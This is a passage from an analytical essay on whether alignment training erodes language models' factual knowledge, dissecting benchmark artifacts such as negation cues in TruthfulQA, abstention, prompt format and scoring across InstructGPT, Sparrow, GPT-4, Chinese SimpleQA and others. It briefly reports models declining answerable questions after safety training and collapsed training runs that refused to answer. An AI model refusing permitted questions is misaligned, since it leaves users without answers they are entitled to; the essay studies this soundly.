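The word "no" appears in 195 of the true answers and 49 of the false ones. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Hedging words are rare in both true and false answers, and dropping them lowers the score by less than a point. Hedging therefore matters much less here than in the written version, where a full abstention always counts as truthful.

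A larger model can score higher without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the answers alone, and it reached 83% on the binary version. But that score reflects knowledge as well as wording, because a model that knows watermelons don't grow in people's stomachs can reject an answer that says they do without reading the question. The six features can't contain such knowledge, so their 68.9% is better evidence of a wording problem.

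Even so, a link between negation and truth isn't necessarily a flaw, because the questions are about common misconceptions, to which the correct reply is often "no" or "nothing happens." Namjoo and colleagues accept this, but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, an answer's wording shouldn't reveal so much about whether it is true.

They also built a cleaned version of the test by removing the pairs that contribute most to the pattern. For each pair $i$, they compute the gap $\Delta z_{i,f}$ between the true and the false answer on each feature $f$, in standard deviations. The pair's score is

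$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\big[\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\big]$$

Here $\beta_f$ is the logistic regression's weight for feature $f$, and $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average gap over all pairs. The last factor is 1 if the pair's gap has the same sign as the average gap, and 0 otherwise. A pair gets a high score if its true answer is "No, nothing happens" and its false answer is a plain assertion. The procedure has four steps.

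1. Remove the pair with the highest score.
2. Refit the regression and recompute all the scores.
3. Repeat until the regression can barely separate true answers from false ones.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that don't bring the pattern back.

Namjoo and colleagues kept 476 pairs, on which the six features give an accuracy of 52.2%. The cleaned set keeps 78 of the 100 pairs in the "misconceptions" category, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions, 3 of 16 about nutrition and 1 of 10 about politics. "Nothing happens" is most often right for questions about superstitions, so the cleaning removes much of what TruthfulQA was meant to test. The smaller set is also less precise. If two models disagree on a quarter of the questions, a gain has to reach about 4.5 points to be significant.

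Namjoo and colleagues tested whether training on TruthfulQA teaches reliance on these cues. They wrote 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the true answer is a short, plain assertion and the false one is longer, opens with a negation and contains a hedge. For each of nine models, they trained one classifier on the model's internal representations using the full test and another using the cleaned set. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier trained on the full test picked the true answer in only 26.7% of the reversed pairs, far worse than guessing, while the one trained on the cleaned set picked it in 45.0%. Cleaning significantly improved accuracy on the reversed pairs for five of the nine models. On 131 ordinary factual pairs, it made no significant difference for any of them.

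The classifier had probably learned the cues, since a score far below chance is otherwise hard to explain. Some of the errors may come from confusion, though, because the reversed answers are odd sentences, such as a claim that knuckle cracking "does not typically pass without consequence". More importantly, these classifiers had learned from TruthfulQA's own labels, which an ordinary chat model has not done unless the test leaked into its training data.

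Model rankings hardly change on the cleaned set, which is the best evidence that the cues do little harm. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models on both the full and the cleaned set, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 would mean identical order. Random sets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them agreed less with the full ranking than the cleaned set did. But the 14 models don't include both the base and chat versions of any model. Preference training could still make a model more likely to choose negated answers, and a ranking of unrelated models would not show that.

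### A gain in TruthfulQA beside a loss in mathematics

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, cited earlier for MMLU and TruthfulQA scores that moved in opposite directions, can help test whether wording cues could explain a TruthfulQA gain. The paper fine-tuned base models on conversations, added a small trainable layer, and trained that layer with DPO on preferences for helpful, honest and harmless replies. At an alignment strength $\lambda$ of 0, the model behaves as it did before DPO; at 1, it applies the preference training as learned; and at 2, it exaggerates the changes DPO made.

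| Score | Qwen2.5-7B, λ = 0, 1, 2 | Llama3.1-8B, λ = 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.37, 58.44, 61.05 | 54.29, 56.90, 61.07 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.22, 72.71, 65.50 | 57.01, 60.65, 54.74 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.39, 70.37, 69.31 | 59.78, 59.91, 60.01 |

The Qwen model gained 4.7 points on TruthfulQA while losing 16.7 in mathematics, so a general improvement in ability is unlikely to explain the gain. The gain may still be real, because a model needs no arithmetic to reject a superstition, and some of the mathematics loss may come from the format of the replies. A higher TruthfulQA score also doesn't have to come with a lower mathematics score, since the Llama model improved on both tests between 0 and 1. But Llama's MMLU score stayed almost level throughout while its TruthfulQA score rose by nearly seven points, so it probably didn't gain much general knowledge.

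The paper doesn't name the version of TruthfulQA, but the reported 56.37% can't be the share of the 817 questions answered correctly, because 460 right answers would give 56.30% and 461 would give 56.43%. The score must come from probabilities, as MC2 does. If it is MC2, the model wrote no answers, so more frequent abstention in conversation can't directly explain the gain, but a greater preference for certain wordings can.

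A rough calculation shows how strong that preference would have to be. Suppose that each question has one true and one false answer, and that the Qwen model initially gives the true one 56.37% of the probability. As in the binary version, 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones open with a negation, independently of each other. Now suppose that alignment multiplies the probability of every answer that opens with a negation by the same factor $k$ and changes nothing else. The true answer's share then rises in the 23.5% of questions where only the true answer opens with a negation, and falls in the 4.5% where only the false one does. The average gain matches the measured one at $\lambda = 1$ (2.1 points) if $k$ is about 1.6, and at $\lambda = 2$ (4.7 points) if $k$ is about 3.5.

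Factors of this size are plausible, because a change in the probability of a single opening word would be enough to produce them. Wording cues could account for the whole gain without the model rejecting any misconception more firmly. But the calculation doesn't show that they did, because the same scores would result if the model had learned to favour "no" only where "no" is right. The paper reports no test that would distinguish these explanations.

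### Evidence of real gains and how to test for them

Some TruthfulQA gains are probably real. With only trivia examples in the prompt, the preference-trained GPT-3 gave almost no uninformative answers, so declining to answer doesn't explain its higher truthfulness score. Filtering the questions against GPT-3 doesn't fully explain the gain either, because Ouyang and colleagues still found a significant improvement on the 380 unfiltered questions, though it was a couple of percentage points smaller. In tasks such as summarising a given text, their models invented facts at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People marked those outputs without using TruthfulQA's answer lists or judges.

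A tendency to say "no" can be part of a real improvement. Someone who asks whether coughing stops a heart attack needs to hear that it doesn't. A base model imitates text in which the myth is common, and post-training may teach the model to correct the myth instead.

Such a gain is still weak evidence about the factual cost. GPT-3 may well have been able to give the correction, but repeated the myth because the prompt made the myth a more likely continuation. Post-training would then have reduced the first section's $P$, the answers that a prompt fails to bring out, without changing the number of facts the model can state. A gain on 817 questions about misconceptions therefore can't cancel a loss on ordinary facts, such as dates and names.

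For the written version, the tester gives both models the same prompt, once with permission to decline and once without, and reports each model's truthful and combined scores. People should grade a sample of replies from both models without knowing which model wrote them, and should count evasive answers, like the one about the penny, separately. If the truthful score rises but the combined score doesn't, the gain comes from declining to answer or from empty replies.

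To find out whether a model rejects misconceptions or just says "no" more often, the tester needs questions to which "no" is the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues wrote control questions by changing one to three words, such as changing "Can people turn into pillars of salt?" to "Can people turn into trees?" These controls showed that the form of the questions didn't cause GPT-3's errors. But "no" is the right answer to both of these questions, so pairs like this can't show whether a model tends to say "no" regardless of the facts. A better control would be a question about a claim that sounds like a myth but is true. The scores in the next table are invented.

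| 100 questions of each kind | Misconceptions rejected | Surprising truths accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50 | 70 |
| After, if the model says "no" more often to everything | 65 | 55 |
| After, if the model has learned to reject misconceptions | 65 | 70 |

TruthfulQA would show the same 15-point gain in both cases, and only the surprising truths tell them apart.

For multiple-choice scores, the tester can apply the earlier correction for how probable each option is without the question. A general bias toward "no" raises an option's probability with and without the question, so the correction mostly removes it. If the gain disappears, it probably came from wording. The tester can also compare the gain on the 476 cleaned pairs with the gain on the 314 that Namjoo and colleagues removed. A much larger gain on the removed pairs would point to wording cues, though it could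 also mean that the model had improved mainly on superstitions. With so few questions, the two gains would have to differ by about seven points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

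## Checking the reported costs one by one

Many claims about the factual cost of alignment rest on a few comparisons published between 2022 and 2024. Some of them tested only translation, or reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage given to the model. A loss on these tasks matters to users, but it doesn't show that the model has forgotten facts.

### Losses in reading and translation

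The best-known reported loss is InstructGPT's. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its post-trained versions on plain-text prompts, with and without solved examples. They scored the outputs automatically, using word-overlap F1 for the questions about passages in SQuAD v2 and DROP, and BLEU for French-to-English translation. BLEU compares the word sequences in a translation with those in a reference translation.

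| 175B model | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned on example answers | Preference-trained | Preference-trained, with pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, no examples | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| SQuAD v2, with examples | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| Translation, no examples | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
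| Translation, with examples | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

Without examples in the prompt, the preference-trained model scored 20.6 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD, 14.5 below on DROP and 14.8 below on translation. Chance can't explain gaps this large on thousands of questions.

The prompt explains part of the preference-trained model's loss on DROP, because adding solved examples cut it to 7.5 points. The effect is clearer in the model fine-tuned on example answers, which trailed GPT-3 by 11.7 points on DROP without examples but led by 0.6 with them. That model could therefore still read the passages and work out the answers. Examples helped much less on SQuAD and translation, where the preference-trained model still lost 17.8 and 13.4 points.

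Abstention may also explain some of the loss on SQuAD. The prompt tells the model to reply "Not in background" if the passage lacks the answer, which is true of about half of the 11,873 questions. A model that always gave this reply would score about 50. The preference-trained model scored slightly above that with examples (51.95) and below it without them (43.68). A model can also lose points for abstaining correctly in different words. "The passage does not say" shares only the word "not" with the expected reply, so it scores 29 out of 100. Preference training could therefore have caused much of the loss by changing how often the model declines, or in what words. The published scores can't be used to check this because they combine questions that have an answer with questions that don't.

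The marking program also read only the first line of each reply, so it would have had nothing to mark if a reply opened with a blank line.

The repair mixed ordinary pre-training text into preference training, with eight text examples for every training episode. With solved examples in the prompt, the repaired model scored 0.2 points above GPT-3 on SQuAD, 1.9 below on DROP and 3.2 below in translation. On SQuAD it lags only when the prompt has no solved examples, although Ouyang and colleagues write that it still lags on all three. The gap on DROP may be chance, because with the larger standard error that Miller found for DROP, a loss must reach about 2.9 points to be significant.

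In tests on a small model, adding enough pre-training text restored both reading scores, whereas a stronger penalty for drifting away from GPT-3 did not, even at 100 times its usual strength. Pre-training text preserves old abilities, but it also gives the model practice at continuing plain text, which is the format of these tests. The repair would have worked whether the model had forgotten old abilities or only needed practice with the format, so it does not prove forgetting.

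Readers also can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation by subtracting one column of the table from the next, because the preference-trained models started from a different fine-tuned model than the one shown. Their starting model had made two passes over the example answers instead of 16, with some pre-training text mixed in.

TruthfulQA was the only one of the paper's tests that measured stored facts, and InstructGPT improved on it. So the most cited alignment tax includes no measured loss of factual knowledge.

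The 2023 study of forgetting by Lin and colleagues compared a better-matched pair, the fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B before and after preference training. The steady losses as the reward rose were again in reading and translation. Scores on the question-answering tests, labelled "common sense", rose before they fell. Only one of these tests, ARC, depends much on stored facts, since RACE is a reading exam and PIQA tests physical common sense.

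Lin and colleagues' remedy, which gives a clue to the cause, was to blend the weights from before and after preference training, in different proportions for different layers. (İrsoy and colleagues' blends were similar, but started from the base model.) Blending raised the scores of Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, by 1.5 points in reading, 0.7 in translation and 0.2 on the common-sense group. With a second Zephyr model, the gains were 1.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A change of 0.2 points could be due to chance even on a test as large as MMLU.

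Restoring some of the old weights therefore helped where the model had to write its answer, but hardly at all where it only had to pick an option. One possible explanation is that preference training mainly changed how the model writes. Another is that reading and translation are more fragile than the ability to recognise a right answer. Yuan's experiment on company filings found both a false loss and a real one, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

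Failed training can also look like massive forgetting. Lin and colleagues describe reinforcement-learning runs in which the model suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence. They ran three seeds and kept the best model. Someone who tested one of the collapsed models would record an enormous alignment tax, even though the model may not have lost any facts.

### Multiple-choice exams without a loss

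Two early reports found that alignment did not lower scores on exam questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) tested DeepMind's Sparrow, which they made from the 70-billion-parameter base model Chinchilla. Reinforcement learning rewarded Sparrow for replies that people preferred and for following 23 rules, such as not making threats. They compared Sparrow with Chinchilla, giving both the same handwritten prompt that showed a well-behaved assistant in conversation, so any effect of the prompt should largely cancel out.

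Glaese and colleagues warn that a standard test prompt would have been very different from anything in Sparrow's reinforcement learning, so they rewrote MMLU's solved examples as turns of a conversation and added them to the usual prompt. They also turned off Sparrow's web search, which would have found many of the questions word for word.

The models did not differ significantly on MMLU, whose 14,041 questions are enough to limit the size of any hidden loss. At 50% accuracy, a measured loss of 1.2 points would have been statistically significant at the 5% level, even in an unpaired comparison. If the measured loss was smaller than that, the 90% interval ends at about 2.2 points or below, and the result would pass an equivalence test with a limit of three points. This applies only to the total score, because the individual subjects have too few questions to tell the models apart.

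The prompt may have favoured Sparrow, which was trained with it extensively during reinforcement learning, whereas the baseline was given it only at test time. Sparrow's better handling of the format could have hidden a small loss of factual knowledge. Testing both models on plain few-shot text as well would have shown how much this mattered, since that format tends to favour the baseline.

MMLU also can't show a change in abstention, because the model has to choose an option, but another of Glaese and colleagues' tests suggests that there was one. On BBQ, a test of social bias, some questions can't be answered from the information given. Reinforcement learning made the model less likely to say "I don't know", and its accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 65%. Abstaining less is the opposite of what people usually assume alignment does, and on an ordinary quiz with written answers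 it could have raised the score by adding lucky guesses.

Sparrow showed no loss on TruthfulQA either. Glaese and colleagues used the version with one true option and counted the option with the highest total probability as the model's answer. Abstention therefore can't explain the result, but the wording cues and the penalty on long options still could.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the final model 74.0%. OpenAI left out free-response questions because how it collected those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. Later papers, including Lin and colleagues' study and *Chinese SimpleQA*, cite this report among the evidence that alignment reduces ability, although its exam average did not fall after post-training.

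The comparison still isn't good evidence that alignment causes no loss of facts. It covers all of post-training, so any practice with exam questions could have offset such a loss. In the average, gains on some exams could also mask losses on others. Multiple-choice questions test only whether the model can recognise the right answer.

The report did find a clear change in calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. On part of MMLU, the average gap between probability and accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after. This makes the probabilities less reliable as a measure of confidence, but it isn't a loss of facts, because the right option can still rank first when its probability is misleading. A change in confidence can still move any score computed from probabilities, such as TruthfulQA's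 MC2, even if the model ranks every option as before.

Exam results are harder to interpret for newer models. In İrsoy and colleagues' tests, base models scored higher than chat models in the earlier Llama generations, but chat models scored higher in the later ones, either because alignment had become less harmful to factual accuracy or because developers had added more practice with test questions.

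### Short factual questions in Chinese

The strongest of the older reports, *Chinese SimpleQA*, tests written answers to factual questions. It has 3,000 questions with short answers that don't change over time, such as the atomic number of carbon, and uses the same three grades and F-score as SimpleQA. The trends varied between base models and their aligned versions, but most models scored significantly lower after alignment. The F-score fell most for two models from the Chinese company Baichuan, by 47% for Baichuan2-7B and 28% for Baichuan2-13B.

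These falls must be relative, because if they were in percentage points, the base version of the 7B model would have scored 61, higher than GPT-4o. If we also assume that the paper's main results for the two models are for the aligned versions, we can estimate how much of the drop could be due to abstention.

| Percent, except where noted | Baichuan2-7B | Baichuan2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's F-score, implied by the fall | 26.4 | 30.3 |
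| Aligned model's F-score | 14.0 | 21.8 |
| Aligned model: right, wrong, not attempted | 12.5, 65.7, 21.8 | 19.1, 56.0, 24.9 |
| Gap in right answers, if the base model attempted everything (points) | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| Share of unattempted questions the aligned model would need to get right to close the gap | 64 | 45 |
| Its accuracy on the questions it attempted | 16.0 | 25.4 |
| Gap left if it did equally well on the unattempted ones (points) | 10.4 | 4.9 |

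Abstention would explain the 7B model's whole gap only if the model could have answered 64% of the questions it skipped correctly. That is very unlikely, since it got only 16% right when it did answer. If each model were as accurate on the questions it skipped as on those it answered, abstention would explain about a quarter of the gap for the 7B model and more than half for the 13B model.

Even this probably overstates how much abstention contributes to the gaps, because models tend to decline the questions they are least likely to get right. But if the base models also left some questions unattempted, they had slightly fewer right answers and the gaps were smaller to begin with. With 10% unattempted, the 7B gap would shrink by about 1.3 points. Chance explains almost none of the 7B gap, since its standard error is about one point.

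Any loss that remains after accounting for abstention could still be a prompt effect. If solved examples helped the base models and the aligned models were given only the question, the aligned models may have failed to produce facts that they still stored. The judge's rules could also inflate the measured loss. The judge marks a reply incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer anywhere, even if the reply resolves the contradiction, and a longer reply has more places where this can happen.

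The way the questions were selected could also inflate the loss. To make the test hard, the paper's team removed every question that four strong models all answered correctly, and all four had been through post-training. Suppose that a base model and its chat version each know six facts that the other doesn't. If the filter removes three of the chat version's six and none of the base model's, the base model leads by three. The effect should be strongest for Qwen2.5-72B, whose chat version was one of the four, and weaker for the Baichuan2 models, which weren't used as filters.

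Despite these doubts, the 7B result is the best candidate among the older reports for a real loss of factual accuracy. It concerns stored facts, the drop is large, and abstention can't plausibly explain most of it. A simple test would settle the question by giving the aligned model the same solved examples inside its chat template, asking for a best guess every time, and counting the right answers again.

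Later results on written answers are mixed. In Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's ListQA, from 2026, the chat model scored higher than the base model in all three pairs, though the two had different prompts. The extra safety training that Sun and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced its right answers on SimpleQA by about three quarters. Both versions were chat models, so a mismatch between base and chat formats can't explain that drop. But safety training may have taught the model to decline, and the scores alone don't show whether it still had the answers it stopped giving.

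### Completing sentences from research papers

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, avoid options, judges and written replies altogether. They take sentences from research papers, cut each one off just before a technical term, and check how highly the model ranks that term as the next word. One prompt in artificial intelligence ends with the words "involved the use of an Experience", and the target is "Replay". (Experience replay is a technique for training a model again on stored examples.)

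They build the test in five steps.

1. A program extracts about 300 keywords for a field from the summaries of papers.
2. It matches each keyword with sentences from the full papers that are close to it in meaning.
3. It lists the terms that are typical of those sentences, leaving out words that are common across the whole field.
4. It cuts sentences off before one of these terms, producing 50 prompts per keyword for each of two ways of choosing the terms.
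5. It records the position of the right token in the model's ranking of all possible next tokens. If a term has several tokens, the program supplies the earlier ones and averages the positions.

The score is a trimmed mean of these ranks, without the best and worst 20%, and a lower score is better. Sharma and colleagues compared base and chat versions from six model families in artificial intelligence, physics, biology and economics. They conclude that instruction tuning generally reduces knowledge of a field, though the amount varies widely between models and fields.

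The method avoids several of the errors discussed so far. A model can't abstain, no judge or parser can misread its reply, and there are no false options with telltale wording. Using ranks instead of probabilities also removes the effect of overconfidence, since a model's confidence can rise or fall without changing the order of its predictions.

The format remains a problem because the test asks a chat model to finish somebody else's sentence, although the model has learned since pre-training to begin a reply after a special marker. Sharma and colleagues consider the format fair to both kinds of model because both learned to predict the next token in pre-training. Adding the chat template wouldn't solve the problem, because the model might then comment on the fragment or start the sentence again.

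An invented example shows how the format could create a loss. Suppose a base model's ranks for the right term in ten prompts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 40 and 900. Leaving out the two best and the two worst gives a mean of 4.0. After post-training, two general words, such as "specific" and "new", move ahead of the right term in every prompt. The trimmed mean rises to 6.0, which is 50% worse, even though the model associates each technical term with its context as strongly as before.

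The targets aren't always facts, either. To complete "Experience" with "Replay", a model only needs to know the phrase. Completing a sentence about two mathematicians who showed a space of evolutionary trees to be "tropical" comes closer to testing a fact, but a model that knows the result might reasonably choose a different word. The sentences also come from RedPajama, a public collection of text for training language models, so some base models may have seen them before. A loss could then reflect weaker memory for exact wording. Testers can avoid this by building the test from newer papers, an option Sharma and colleagues present as one of the method's main advantages.

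The method's results also correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with those from a test that experts had written from a deep learning textbook. This is good evidence that the automatic prompts can replace handwritten ones, but it doesn't show that the method treats base and chat models equally, because two tests with the same bias can still correlate closely.

The losses vary between fields, which is some evidence against a pure format effect. If chat models were only worse at finishing sentences, a given model would probably lose about as much in biology as in economics. However, fields also differ in how predictable their sentences are, so the variation doesn't prove forgetting. A better check would turn the same facts into questions and put them to both models, with solved examples in each model's usual format. If the loss persisted, the completion format would be an unlikely explanation.

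### Better recall after reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and Mireshghallah, November 2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning recalled structured knowledge better than their base and fine-tuned counterparts. This challenges the idea that reinforcement learning generally damages memory. One test asked about medical codes, which form a tree of chapters, categories and individual conditions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 24 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same family.

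Most of this gain came from better use of knowledge that DeepSeek-V3 already had. When the prompt guided DeepSeek-V3 through the tree step by step, the gap shrank from 24 points to seven. At least 17 points therefore belonged to $P$, the first section's term for answers that the ordinary prompt failed to bring out. The ordinary prompt exaggerated the gain here, just as a poor prompt for a chat model exaggerates a loss.

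The result has limited bearing on alignment. The reinforcement learning mainly trained reasoning, not harmlessness or politeness, and DeepSeek-V3 had itself been through post-training. Reasoning may also help less with isolated facts, such as a person's date of birth, because unlike a tree of codes, they give a model no structure to search. Still, the study refutes the general claim that reinforcement learning must weaken memory to improve reasoning.

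The same paper compared the internal states of the fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained models. The states were very similar when the models processed a statement of fact, such as what a particular code stands for, but differed noticeably more when they processed the corresponding question. This fits the idea that training changed how the models retrieve a fact and left the stored fact mostly unchanged.

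*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and reached a compatible conclusion. Post-training did not change where in the network the models stored facts, though it adapted some representations and added new ones. The internal direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed much the same, while the direction linked to refusal changed. If this holds generally, a chat model's missing answers are more likely to come from a change in how it responds than from erased facts.

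Such studies can't replace a test of the model's answers, because an internal state can look almost unchanged even when the fact is no longer recoverable. Averaging similarity over many facts could also hide the loss of a few, and losing a few would be enough to cause a drop of two or three points.

### Verdicts on the reported costs

None of the comparisons so far, including those from 2026, controls for prompt format, scoring and abstention all at once when comparing a base model with its chat version. İrsoy and colleagues gave both models the same plain-text examples but no chat template. ListQA used different prompts for the two kinds of model. The comparison of 95 models varied the scoring but didn't measure abstention. *Chinese SimpleQA* counted abstentions but didn't ask the models for the answers they had withheld. The verdicts below are therefore judgments about which explanations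 haven't been ruled out, and a single well-controlled study could change several of them.

In the table, "survives" means the known artifacts don't explain the result, and "shrinks" means they explain a substantial part of it. The first four rows concern reading or translation, so even a loss that survives there isn't a factual cost.

| Reported result | Likely artifact | Direction of bias | Verdict |
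|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: loss of 18 to 21 points on SQuAD | Declining too rarely or in the wrong words; word-overlap marking | Inflates the loss | Cannot be told; absent in the repaired model when it sees examples |
| InstructGPT: loss of 14.5 points on DROP | No solved examples in the prompt | Inflates the loss | Shrinks to 7.5 points with examples, and to 1.9 in the repaired model |
| InstructGPT: loss of 13 to 15 points in translation | Marking by overlap with one reference | Probably inflates the loss | Survives; about 3 points remain after the repair, with examples |
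| OpenLLaMA-3B: falling reading and translation scores as the reward rises | Changes in length and wording | Inflates the loss | Cannot be told |
| Sparrow: no loss on MMLU | Practice with the conversation prompt | Hides a loss | Survives; any loss in this format is probably below about 2 points |
| GPT-4: no loss on multiple-choice exams | Practice with exam questions; averaging over exams | Hides a loss | Cannot be told |
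| GPT-4: worse calibration | None that is obvious | None known | Survives, but is not a loss of facts |
| Baichuan2-7B: F-score down 47% on Chinese questions | Abstention; possibly the prompt | Inflates the loss | Shrinks, by perhaps a quarter for abstention; the rest may be real |
| Baichuan2-13B: F-score down 28% on the same questions | Abstention; possibly the prompt | Inflates the loss | Shrinks, by perhaps half or more |
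| Six model families: lower ranking of technical terms after instruction tuning | Sentence completion suits base models | Inflates the loss | Cannot be told |
| Reinforcement learning said to damage stored knowledge | Prompts that fail to bring out structured knowledge | Exaggerates the gain found on medical codes | Reverses on that test; a lead of 7 of the 24 points remains with a guided prompt |
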